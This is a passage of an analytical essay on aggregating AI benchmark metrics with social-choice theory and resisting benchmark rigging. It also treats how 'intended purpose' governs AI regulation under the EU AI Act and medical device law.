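Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these problems in results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from Stanford's HELM evaluation project. They treated metrics, such as accuracy and speed, as the voters. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old, so the rankings themselves are out of date. These are the results for three of them in formal logic:

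| | Accuracy | Response time | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| Second | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| Third | GPT-3.5 (40%) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. Rankings don't record how large the difference is on each metric. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by being 0.08 seconds faster and a fraction of a byte shorter, even though GPT-4 is 25 percentage points more accurate.

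The researchers searched for cycles and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects, but most comparisons didn't produce one. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but in 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it moved Claude down to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

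### When the rankings fit on a line

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. Real rankings may follow a pattern that rules out cycles, the best known being single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a single line so that each ranking gets steadily worse on either side of its top model.

For questions about human ageing, Gordienko and colleagues could place three models on a line, with an earlier version of GPT-4 between GPT-3.5 and a later version of GPT-4. The later GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest output. The earlier GPT-4 never came last, and it beat each of the others on two of the three metrics.

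This prevents cycles because, of any three models on the line (left, middle and right), the middle one never comes last in a ranking. If most rankings put left above middle, those rankings must also put middle above right, and therefore left above right, so the majority can't form a cycle from left to middle to right and back to left. The same argument rules out a cycle in the other direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent ranking whenever the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. No line makes the rankings of X, Y and Z single-peaked, because each model comes last in one use. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, recommends checking this as an exercise.

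Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 settings, each a combination of a set of models and a set of metrics. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Settings with similar metrics raise this share. Four of the six metrics were slightly different ways of counting correct answers, and the rankings were single-peaked in every subject in 411 of the 415 settings that used only those four, compared with about a third of the settings that included speed or output length.

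These results also don't show whether rankings by use would fit on a line. They might fit on one that runs from cautious models to adventurous ones. A cautious model could be best for triage, an adventurous one for poetry, and one in between for business emails. Even if the rankings don't fit on a line, cycles should be rare if models rank similarly across uses, as EconEvals found for many work activities.

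An evaluator can also check directly for a consistent majority ranking. If there isn't one, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other. If no model does, they recommend reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tests, 40 gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a model that beat all the rest, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist, which may be enough for somebody choosing a model.

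### Rigging the vote

The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) compares training a model on a benchmark's questions to bribing voters. For each of 22 models on MMLU, it calculates how many of the 57 subjects the developer would have to train on to reach first place. The median across models was 16 subjects under the mean score, 23 under the median score, 29 under pairwise majority and 44.5 under the mean win rate.

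An invented case shows why the numbers differ so much. Suppose that in every subject the leader scores 70%, while the cheat's model scores 60% and ranks fifth. Training on a subject raises the model's score there to 100%. Under the mean, the model trails by 570 points in total and gains 40 for each subject it trains on, so 15 subjects are enough. Under pairwise majority, it has to beat the leader in 29 subjects. The mean win rate counts only how many rivals the model beats, so its 30-point margin over the leader in those subjects doesn't matter. The leader starts 228 wins ahead, and training on each subject closes the gap by five, so the cheat needs 46 subjects.

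The study assumes that cheating works perfectly, so that a model gets full marks on every subject in its training data and does no worse on the others. Real cheating would probably take more effort. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the mean win rate was again the hardest to rig. Models had to cheat on a median of 22 tasks to rank first by mean win rate, compared with 13 by mean score. Strong models need to cheat on far fewer subjects. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could rank first by mean score by cheating on five subjects or fewer, and one could do so by mean win rate.

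This is a good argument for the mean win rate, but it covers only one way of cheating. A developer might also change the order by entering extra models, as W did, without training on anything. HELM originally used the mean win rate because its tests had different metrics. In 2025 it used the mean score for a newer leaderboard, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison.

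### Leaderboards for more than one group

A leaderboard could also try to place a good model for each large group of users near the top, rather than look for the best model for everyone. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, which 60% of users rank a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank in reverse. Arena, the chatbot-voting website, fits a single quality score to each model, so its top three would be a, b and c, the three models that the minority ranks lowest.

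A top list of $k$ models is locally stable if, for each model outside the list, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to every model on the list. In the example, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is over the limit of one third, so the list is not stable. Replacing c with f makes it stable.

Ordinary voting totals can't reveal the problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population that gives the same result for every pair of models, but in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. A leaderboard needs several votes from each person to tell the two populations apart. Haghtalab and colleagues' method chooses which pairs to show each user as the votes come in, so it can't be used on votes that Arena has already collected.

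The proven guarantee is weak, since it limits the share of dissatisfied users to a little over $16/k$ for a shortlist of $k$ models, which is more than 100% for a top ten. In simulations based on Arena's data, the method met the stricter $1/k$ limit every time, while Arena's scoring sometimes didn't. But local stability protects only large groups. If 2% of users need medical advice and no model in the top ten is safe for them, the list can still meet the $1/k$ limit, which is 10%.

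### Letting each user set the weights

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype leaderboard where users choose and weight the kinds of request they care about and see the models reordered. About 30% of the requests in its Arena data concerned programming or AI development, so a school choosing a model as a tutor would want to remove most of them. Focusing on one category changes the ranking only slightly in many cases but a lot in some. For example, no Claude model was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data.

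Users still have to compare poems with diagnoses when they set the weights, but they do so for their own purposes, and nobody else has to accept the weights they choose. Reweighting doesn't improve the judgments within a category, though. On maths questions where one answer was right and the other wrong, Arena's voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. Jung and colleagues tried the prototype with just ten people, so it isn't clear how well users in general would choose their weights.

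Using many weightings also makes the test questions unreliable sooner. Developers look at a leaderboard, adjust their models and submit again, so the models gradually adapt to the particular questions in the test, even if the developers never see them. Organisers of a single ranking can limit this by announcing only clear new records. When many weightings are possible, far more submissions set a record under at least one, and each announcement reveals some information about the test questions.

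Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* how much larger the test must be in the worst case. With a fixed number of criteria, the test needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. As criteria are added, the required size rises exponentially until it reaches the square root of the number of submissions. Ignoring constants, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000 for a million submissions.

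They also attacked four real benchmarks. Each attack submitted thousands of systems that sent every question to one of two existing models at random, then combined the systems that happened to score well. The combined system counted as a false winner if it came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. This happened in 95% of trials when the leaderboard showed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one dominated, and in 49% when it showed only new records for a single overall score. The gap between the two rates ranged across benchmarks from 99% against 1% to 88% against 76%.

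These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Organisers could reduce the risk by offering a few fixed weightings, but these would not suit every user.

### Equal votes for unequal stakes

Giving every use one vote weights the uses equally, even though combining rankings is meant to avoid comparing their stakes. In the original example, model A is better for emails and code review, and model B is better for triage. A wins by two votes to one, however much harm a missed emergency does. If triage for adults, children and infants counted as three uses, B could win by three votes to two.

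This objection is largely right. Elections give people equal votes because each person has an equal claim to a say, but uses such as email drafting and triage have no such equal claim. The economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings alone contain too little information for good social choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that relying on rankings may be easier to justify in a vote than in a judgment about which option is better for society. Choosing a model for the public looks more like that kind of judgment.

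An evaluator could give some uses more votes, based on how often people rely on them or how much the work is worth. But votes still don't reflect how much better one model is than another. A model that misses one fewer emergency per million requests would get all of triage's votes, just as it would if it missed a thousand fewer.

People who can't put a number on a missed diagnosis may still be sure that it is worse than a bad poem. They could rank models by diagnosis and use poetry only to break ties. In Arrow's terms, diagnosis would be a dictator, and the rule would meet all the other conditions. Dictatorship is much less objectionable here than in politics, because a use, unlike a voter, can't be treated unfairly. But the slightest improvement in diagnosis would outweigh any loss in everything else.

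An evaluator who refuses every comparison between uses, including giving them equal votes, can rely only on dominance, which can't choose between A and B. Equal votes are easiest to defend when the uses are about equally serious, but the evaluator can't know that without comparing the stakes.

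## Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Any method of combining uses requires someone to decide which uses count. The EU AI Act leaves much of that decision to the provider, whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider states what the system is for, and most of the legal duties depend on that statement. Deployers, who use a system professionally, have lighter duties.

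In the European Commission's text of Article 3, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its materials, including the context and conditions of use. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, if a company sells a sepsis predictor for adults and a hospital runs it on children, the hospital is misusing it in a way the company could have foreseen.

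Article 3 also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so strictly speaking nobody can measure the performance of a system without one. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. This is close to expected loss, although the Act gives no formula for combining the two.

### What follows from the purpose

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* text sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws. A system is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission's *AI Act* overview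 gives the examples of scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan.

Providers can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. They must document their reasons, and they can never exempt a system that profiles people.

Once a system is classified as high-risk, its intended purpose also determines how the provider must evaluate it. Under the European Commission's *Article 9* text, providers must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and must also estimate the risks under foreseeable misuse. The text is less clear about whether they must reduce the risks of misuse, because one paragraph limits the required measures to risks from the intended use, while a later one refers to all the risks the provider has evaluated.

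Providers must test a high-risk AI system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and its instructions must declare that level and the metrics used. Under Article 8, compliance with the high-risk requirements as a whole also depends partly on the system's intended purpose.

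Specifying an intended purpose under the Act is similar to decision-analytic evaluation, because a well-written purpose identifies three of the four parts of a use: the actions people will take, the outcomes that matter and the people affected. It usually leaves out the fourth, which is how bad each kind of error would be.

An invented example shows how much that omission matters. An employer uses a system to shortlist candidates from 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are suitable. Interviewing an unsuitable applicant costs the employer €200. Rejecting a suitable one costs the employer €500 and the applicant €5,000, because the applicant loses the chance of a job. The system has a strict setting and a lenient one.

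| | Strict | Lenient | Reject everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants rejected | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Unsuitable applicants interviewed | 90 | 360 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 63% | 90% |
| Cost to the employer | €38,000 | €77,000 | €50,000 |
| Cost to employer and applicants | €238,000 | €127,000 | €550,000 |

The intended purpose is the same in every column, but a different option comes first under each way of scoring. The strict setting is best for the employer, the lenient setting is best once the applicants' losses are counted, and rejecting everyone has the highest accuracy.

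The Act rules out some of these scores. Providers must consider fundamental rights, so they can't ignore the rejected applicants, and plain accuracy would be hard to defend as appropriate to recruitment. The intended purpose determines the uses for which a provider must weigh errors, but nothing in Articles 9 or 15 sets their relative weights. The remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable", and in practice the provider makes that judgment first.

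Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply, were supposed to help providers. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the others.

### A separate chapter for models

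The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by the risk of its uses, which left no obvious place for a model without a particular use. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose models. The EU published the final Act in July 2024. The European Parliament summarises it as regulating systems by their risks and models by their capabilities.

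The chapter applies regardless of what a customer builds with the model, and it has a stricter tier for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk that comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or security. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

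Like minimax regret, a definition relative to the most advanced models has the weakness that its result depends on what else is available. If other companies release much better models, an older model may no longer match the most advanced ones, but it would still help somebody planning an attack just as much.

A model provider has to manage systemic risk without knowing every use of its model, so many of its duties concern the company itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one example, the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these providers that covers who is responsible within a company. Providers must assign four kinds of responsibility (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy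 attitude to risk. A company can do all this without deciding how bad one error is compared with another.

The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, and the European Parliament points out that following the Code can't create this presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

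The rules for models also apply earlier than the high-risk rules. The chapter on models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. In July 2026 an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

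The Omnibus made some classifications depend even more on what the provider intends. The original Act treated a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The recitals (introductory explanations) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describe this as too broad. They say a component should now count only if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component that the provider intends solely for convenience or efficiency doesn't count.

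### The draft guidelines of May 2026

Under the Act, a chatbot is a general-purpose AI system, meaning a system that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. Because it is a system and not only a model, the high-risk rules can apply to it in addition to the rules for models, which raises the question of what its intended purpose is.

Before the Commission gave an answer, several lawyers quoted in *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an MLex article on CEE Legal Matters, saw arguments on both sides. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance thought providers could argue that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it. That argument would move most of the responsibility for high-risk uses to the customer. Regulators might reply that a provider whose usage policy permits a high-risk use has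 accepted it as one of the system's functions.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) ask providers to describe a system's intended use without ambiguity, including each context if there are several (paragraph 11). If a provider's materials present a general-purpose system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the system is then high-risk (paragraph 12). This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

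A sentence in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses isn't enough to avoid this. Limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials, so the exclusion fails if the examples or marketing promote a high-risk use. Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the assessment and national authorities supervise it.

In the draft's chapter on Annex III, the European Commission explains that having a person check the outputs doesn't change a system's intended purpose, so it can't by itself take the system off the list of high-risk uses. Providers must also classify a system before they put it on the market, whether or not anyone has used it in a high-risk way.

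According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), paragraph 12 creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, so the presumption could be difficult to rebut. This seems right. The firm also writes that the user of a general-purpose system, not the provider, defines its intended purpose, but this is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which refers only to the provider's intention. A user can change the purpose and thereby take on the provider's duties, but until then the provider's materials determine the purpose.

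Paragraph 12 stretches the text of the Act. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, even when it is foreseeable. Under the draft, a foreseeable use that the provider has not mentioned is part of the intended purpose, but the same use is misuse if the provider has consistently excluded it. The Commission can reasonably reply that an advertisement for a tool that helps with any task at work specifies a use, though a very broad one. This argument is weaker for a provider that describes its chatbot vaguely and has never mentioned recruitment.

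Courts could disagree with the European Commission, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines, but the Commission published a draft on 19 May, and the consultation ended on 23 July. In early September, the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described them as a draft. The compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

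### How far this resembles a worst-case rule

Under paragraph 12, a single high-risk use is enough to make the whole system high-risk, however rare that use is. It makes no difference whether people screen job applicants in a tenth of their requests or in one in a million. If $U(M)$ is the set of uses that the provider's materials cover, and $h(u)$ is 1 for a high-risk use and 0 for any other, the classification of system $M$ is

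$$C(M)=\max_{u\in U(M)} h(u).$$

This has the same form as minimax loss, $\max_u L_u(M)$, so good performance on emails can't offset anything.

But $h$ depends only on the use, whereas a loss also depends on how well the model performs. Models A and B would get the same classification if they were marketed the same way, even though B misses far fewer emergencies. Lawmakers judged the stakes when they listed the high-risk uses, but they did so in advance, without reference to any particular model.

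The provider also has some control over the set of uses. Under the draft guidelines, a provider that clearly excludes recruitment from all its materials is doing what the Commission asks, whereas a developer who dropped its model's weakest use from a worst-case evaluation would be cheating. The rule therefore covers only the foreseeable uses that the provider hasn't credibly ruled out. A chatbot that refused to compare CVs would support the exclusion better than a contract term, because what is feasible with the system counts under paragraph 12.

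Classification also imposes duties on the provider of a high-risk system, rather than scoring or banning the system. The provider can sell it after meeting the requirements. If the system's intended purpose covers several uses in Annex III, Article 9 seems to require suitable metrics and thresholds for each. A chatbot whose materials exclude no uses could therefore need a lot of testing, which gives providers a strong reason to exclude uses where it might have helped.

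The Act's closest thing to a worst-case rule is in Article 9, on risk management. Providers must ensure that the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable, and that the overall risk is too. A system therefore can't make up for one unacceptable hazard by being very safe in other respects. In evaluation terms, this is a minimum standard for each hazard combined with a limit on total risk, although the Act doesn't specify either level.

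### A chatbot that screens applicants

Suppose an employer pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank the applicants. Annex III covers recruitment, and the draft treats tasks like ranking as influencing the decision. According to DLA Piper, tools that filter, score or rank candidates will usually be high-risk, while tools that only put CV data into a standard format, detect duplicates or schedule interviews may be exempt.

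An employer can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by splitting the work among several AI agents. If one agent extracts each applicant's experience, another scores it and a third drafts the rejections, the European Commission would treat the three agents as a single system, because together they serve a high-risk purpose.

Who has to comply depends on the chatbot's marketing. Under the draft guidelines there are three main possibilities.

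| The provider's materials | Classification | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Offer help with any office task and exclude nothing | High-risk from the start | The chatbot company |
| Exclude recruitment in the terms of service, but show CV screening in advertisements | High-risk from the start | The chatbot company |
| Clearly exclude recruitment everywhere | High-risk once the employer changes the purpose | The employer |

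The last row follows from the European Commission's *Article 25* text. Anyone who changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, and the original company stops being the provider of that specific system. So the employer has to manage the risks, test the chatbot and declare its accuracy, even though it may know nothing about how the chatbot works.

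Normally, the original company would have to help. The Omnibus specified that this means providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the duty doesn't apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer in the last row is therefore likely to need the most information and to have the weakest claim to the company's help.

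Article 25 also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a written agreement about information and access with the suppliers of their components, including AI models. The exception doesn't mention this agreement, so the employer might still be able to ask for one, but a company that has forbidden the use of its model for recruitment has little reason to sign.

Putting the employer in charge has some advantages for evaluation. Unlike the chatbot company, the employer knows whether the vacancy is for a surgeon or a summer job, how many people will apply, and whether a manager will read the rejected CVs. It can therefore describe the use and estimate the loss from each kind of error much better. But it can't retrain the model, or easily find out how often the model misjudges people with unusual careers. The chatbot company can reduce the errors, so a good evaluation needs both of them.

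The supply chain is often longer than this. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, companies that fine-tune the models (train them further for a purpose), companies that integrate them into products, and deployers. A specialist firm might fine-tune a model on past hiring decisions and sell it to employers as a recruitment tool. That firm would be the provider of a high-risk system in the ordinary way and better placed than most employers to test it.

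The outcome is less clear if a single employee screens CVs with the chatbot without telling anyone. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the rule could be a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. According to the article on CEE Legal Matters, a provider that fails to meet its duties can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

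An employer could argue that the employee has misused the chatbot by ignoring its instructions, rather than changed its purpose, because the provider's materials specify that purpose. But if merely using a system differently could never change its purpose, Article 25 would hardly ever apply to deployers, even though it names them. A sensible test might be whether the company has adopted the practice, for example by putting it in its hiring procedure. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle this.

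Systems can be as hard to count as uses. The MLex article considers what would happen if OpenAI banned CV screening on ChatGPT for all but a few valuable clients. Either all of ChatGPT or only the version those clients use could then be high-risk. The article suggests treating the versions as different systems because they have different purposes, so that the other customers don't take on duties for a use they aren't allowed. That seems reasonable, but it means a contract can turn one system into two without any change to the software.

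Supervision is also divided between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the company that did. National authorities still supervise other organisations that deploy these systems. If an employer screens applicants with a chatbot from the company that made the model, the AI Office would normally supervise the chatbot company and a national authority would supervise the employer, so neither would directly oversee the whole use.

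### ESM3 and misuse of a specialised model

The Act regulates systems by purpose and models by generality, so a dangerous model can fall outside the main rules for both. ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, may be an example. It is similar to a language model but works with proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, it can fill in the rest, which lets researchers design proteins that don't exist in nature. The same ability might help somebody design a more harmful toxin or alter a virus.

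ESM3 probably isn't a general-purpose model under the Act. The definition requires a model to show significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but ESM3 can't write an email or review code. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a general-purpose model can typically generate text, speech, images or video, and ESM3 generates none of these.

Designing enzymes, predicting structures and developing antibodies could count as distinct tasks, depending on how finely one divides the work. Evaluators had the same problem when they tried to count the uses of a chatbot. But if every model that does several things within one science were general-purpose, the term would lose most of its meaning.

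If ESM3 doesn't meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, it can't be in the systemic-risk tier, however much harm it might do, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk from general-purpose models. Its training also took about $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the amount above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities.

The high-risk rules don't cover the misuse of a protein design model to make toxins. Protein design isn't one of the areas listed in Annex III, and the provider doesn't intend that use. Article 9 requires providers to consider misuse only if their system is already high-risk for another reason. The provider of a protein model may therefore have no duty under the Act to consider misuse, although a provider of recruitment software does.

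A worst-case evaluation would judge the two products by the most harmful thing somebody could do with each, regardless of how general they are. On that basis ESM3 might deserve more scrutiny than many chatbots, though how much more depends on how much it would help an attacker. A designed sequence is a long way from a working weapon, because somebody would still have to make the protein and test it.

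### Regulating uses, models or both

Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation because they are so general and adaptable. They recommend that policymakers concentrate on uses and on the constraints available elsewhere in the supply chain. This fits their point that harm comes from a model and its setting together. It also fits decision-analytic evaluation, because a regulator who starts from a use such as recruitment knows whose losses to count.

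Regulating uses works best when an identifiable organisation adopts the model for a known job. Authorities can ask an employer how it tested its screening tool, and fine the employer if it didn't. Regulating uses is much less effective against somebody who wants help with a cyberattack, since that person won't register the use or test it for safety. If a flaw in a model affects thousands of products, it is also wasteful to make every customer discover the flaw separately when the model's developer could fix it once.

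The case for regulating models rests on these weaknesses. Only the developer can change the training, examine the model's internal workings or withhold it from release. But a regulator who looks only at the model will struggle to decide how well it must perform, because that depends on how it is used.

The EU regulates both how AI is used and what models can do. This seems the right general approach, since employers should answer for how they choose staff and developers for dangerous capabilities. But the Act uses generality to decide which models the capability rules cover, and generality is a poor guide to danger. A model that can help make a toxin is dangerous even if it can do little else. Generality still matters, because flaws in a widely used model spread to many products.

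The Omnibus avoids this problem in its ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that providers intend for this purpose. The recitals explain that it also covers any system for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Describing a product as a general image editor doesn't exempt it, however many other things it can do.

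Lawmakers could write a similar rule for help with biological weapons, which could apply to both ESM3 and a chatbot. It would be harder to enforce, because an investigator can recognise a banned image by looking at it, but finding out whether a protein is dangerous may take laboratory work that is itself unsafe. The rule would also have to allow legitimate research, since scientists developing vaccines and antidotes need to study some of the same proteins.

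## Intended purpose in medical device law

European medical device law used the concept of intended purpose for decades before the AI Act adopted it. A stated purpose should be most likely to lead evaluators to a suitable loss in medicine, where decision-analytic evaluation is most developed. But *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the public increasingly relies on general-purpose chatbots for health decisions, even though the chatbots come with statements against such use.

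### How a purpose makes software a device

In the EU and the UK, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease. According to *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* (2026), from the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), the manufacturer's own materials determine that purpose, as they do under the AI Act. If two companies sold identical step counters, one as a fitness aid and the other for monitoring patients with heart failure, only the second would be a medical device.

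American law also starts from what a product is for. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the legal definition of a medical device, which includes machines and similar articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in its cure, treatment or prevention. The definition excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

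Because of that exclusion, a company's description of its product can determine whether the FDA reviews it. Companies present most of the tens of thousands of mental health apps as wellness products, which the FDA doesn't review. By November 2025 it had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI. Many of the other apps may only help people relax, but the companies haven't had to prove that.

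The United States also exempts some software that advises clinicians. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* (2024) lists the conditions: the advice can't be urgent and must come with alternatives, reasons and evidence, and the software can't process medical images or signals. The EU treats similar software as a device of at least moderate risk.

The American exemption depends on clinicians being able to check the reasons for the advice themselves. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) argues that language models don't meet this condition. A model's explanation is also generated text, which may not reflect how the model arrived at its advice, and it may cite a real study that doesn't support the claim. A clinician who reads such an explanation may feel reassured without being any better at catching errors.

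### From purpose to evidence

The purpose of a device also determines its risk class, and the class determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if the resulting decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

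Like the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Rule 11 is a coarse judgment about the consequences of errors. It depends on how bad an error could be, but doesn't specify how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a missed case. It does make that question easier to answer, because the manufacturer must provide clinical evidence that the device achieves its purpose. The manufacturer therefore knows which patients and which outcome to study, and evaluators can use the results to calculate net benefit.

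In the United States, most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale with the same intended use, known as the predicate. A device without a predicate usually needs the De Novo route instead, and the riskiest devices need full approval. The purpose a manufacturer chooses therefore influences which product the FDA will compare its own with.

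A company that adapts a general-purpose model to one medical task still has trouble fitting it into this system. EU law requires the manufacturer to define, estimate and reduce the device's risks, and *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the model's general capabilities conflict with this approach. The maker of a dose calculator can list most of the ways it might go wrong. A chatbot fine-tuned on cardiology can still answer a question about pregnancy, and the company may have no evidence on how well it does so.

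### Device-like advice from general chatbots

In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether two general models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, would stay within the American exemption. They wrote scenarios in which a clinician describes a case, asks for advice, and asks again as the patient's condition changes. They gave the models either one or several examples of answers that would not count as a device under FDA guidance. Because the same input can produce different answers, they ran every combination of inputs five times and recorded the share of answers that met the criteria for a device.

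Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that both models gave device-like advice in many clinical settings despite the examples, especially in emergencies, where the FDA assumes that clinicians don't have time to review the advice properly. When a patient had probably suffered a cardiac arrest, both models recommended calling an ambulance and giving aspirin, which Weissman considered reasonable for a bystander. Both also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested inserting an intravenous catheter, which only a trained clinician should do.

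The study classified the kind of advice the models gave but did not measure how much harm it would do. Telling someone to call an ambulance can count as device-like even when the advice is correct. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may follow such limits better. Still, the result is evidence that instructions and examples alone may not keep a general model within a narrow purpose.

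Whether a model is legally a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intended it for. Neither company had marketed its model for clinical decisions, so neither model was necessarily a device.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

That defence is harder to use for a product with "Health" in its name. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records and wellness apps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, it can help people understand recent test results and prepare for appointments, but "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company estimates that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

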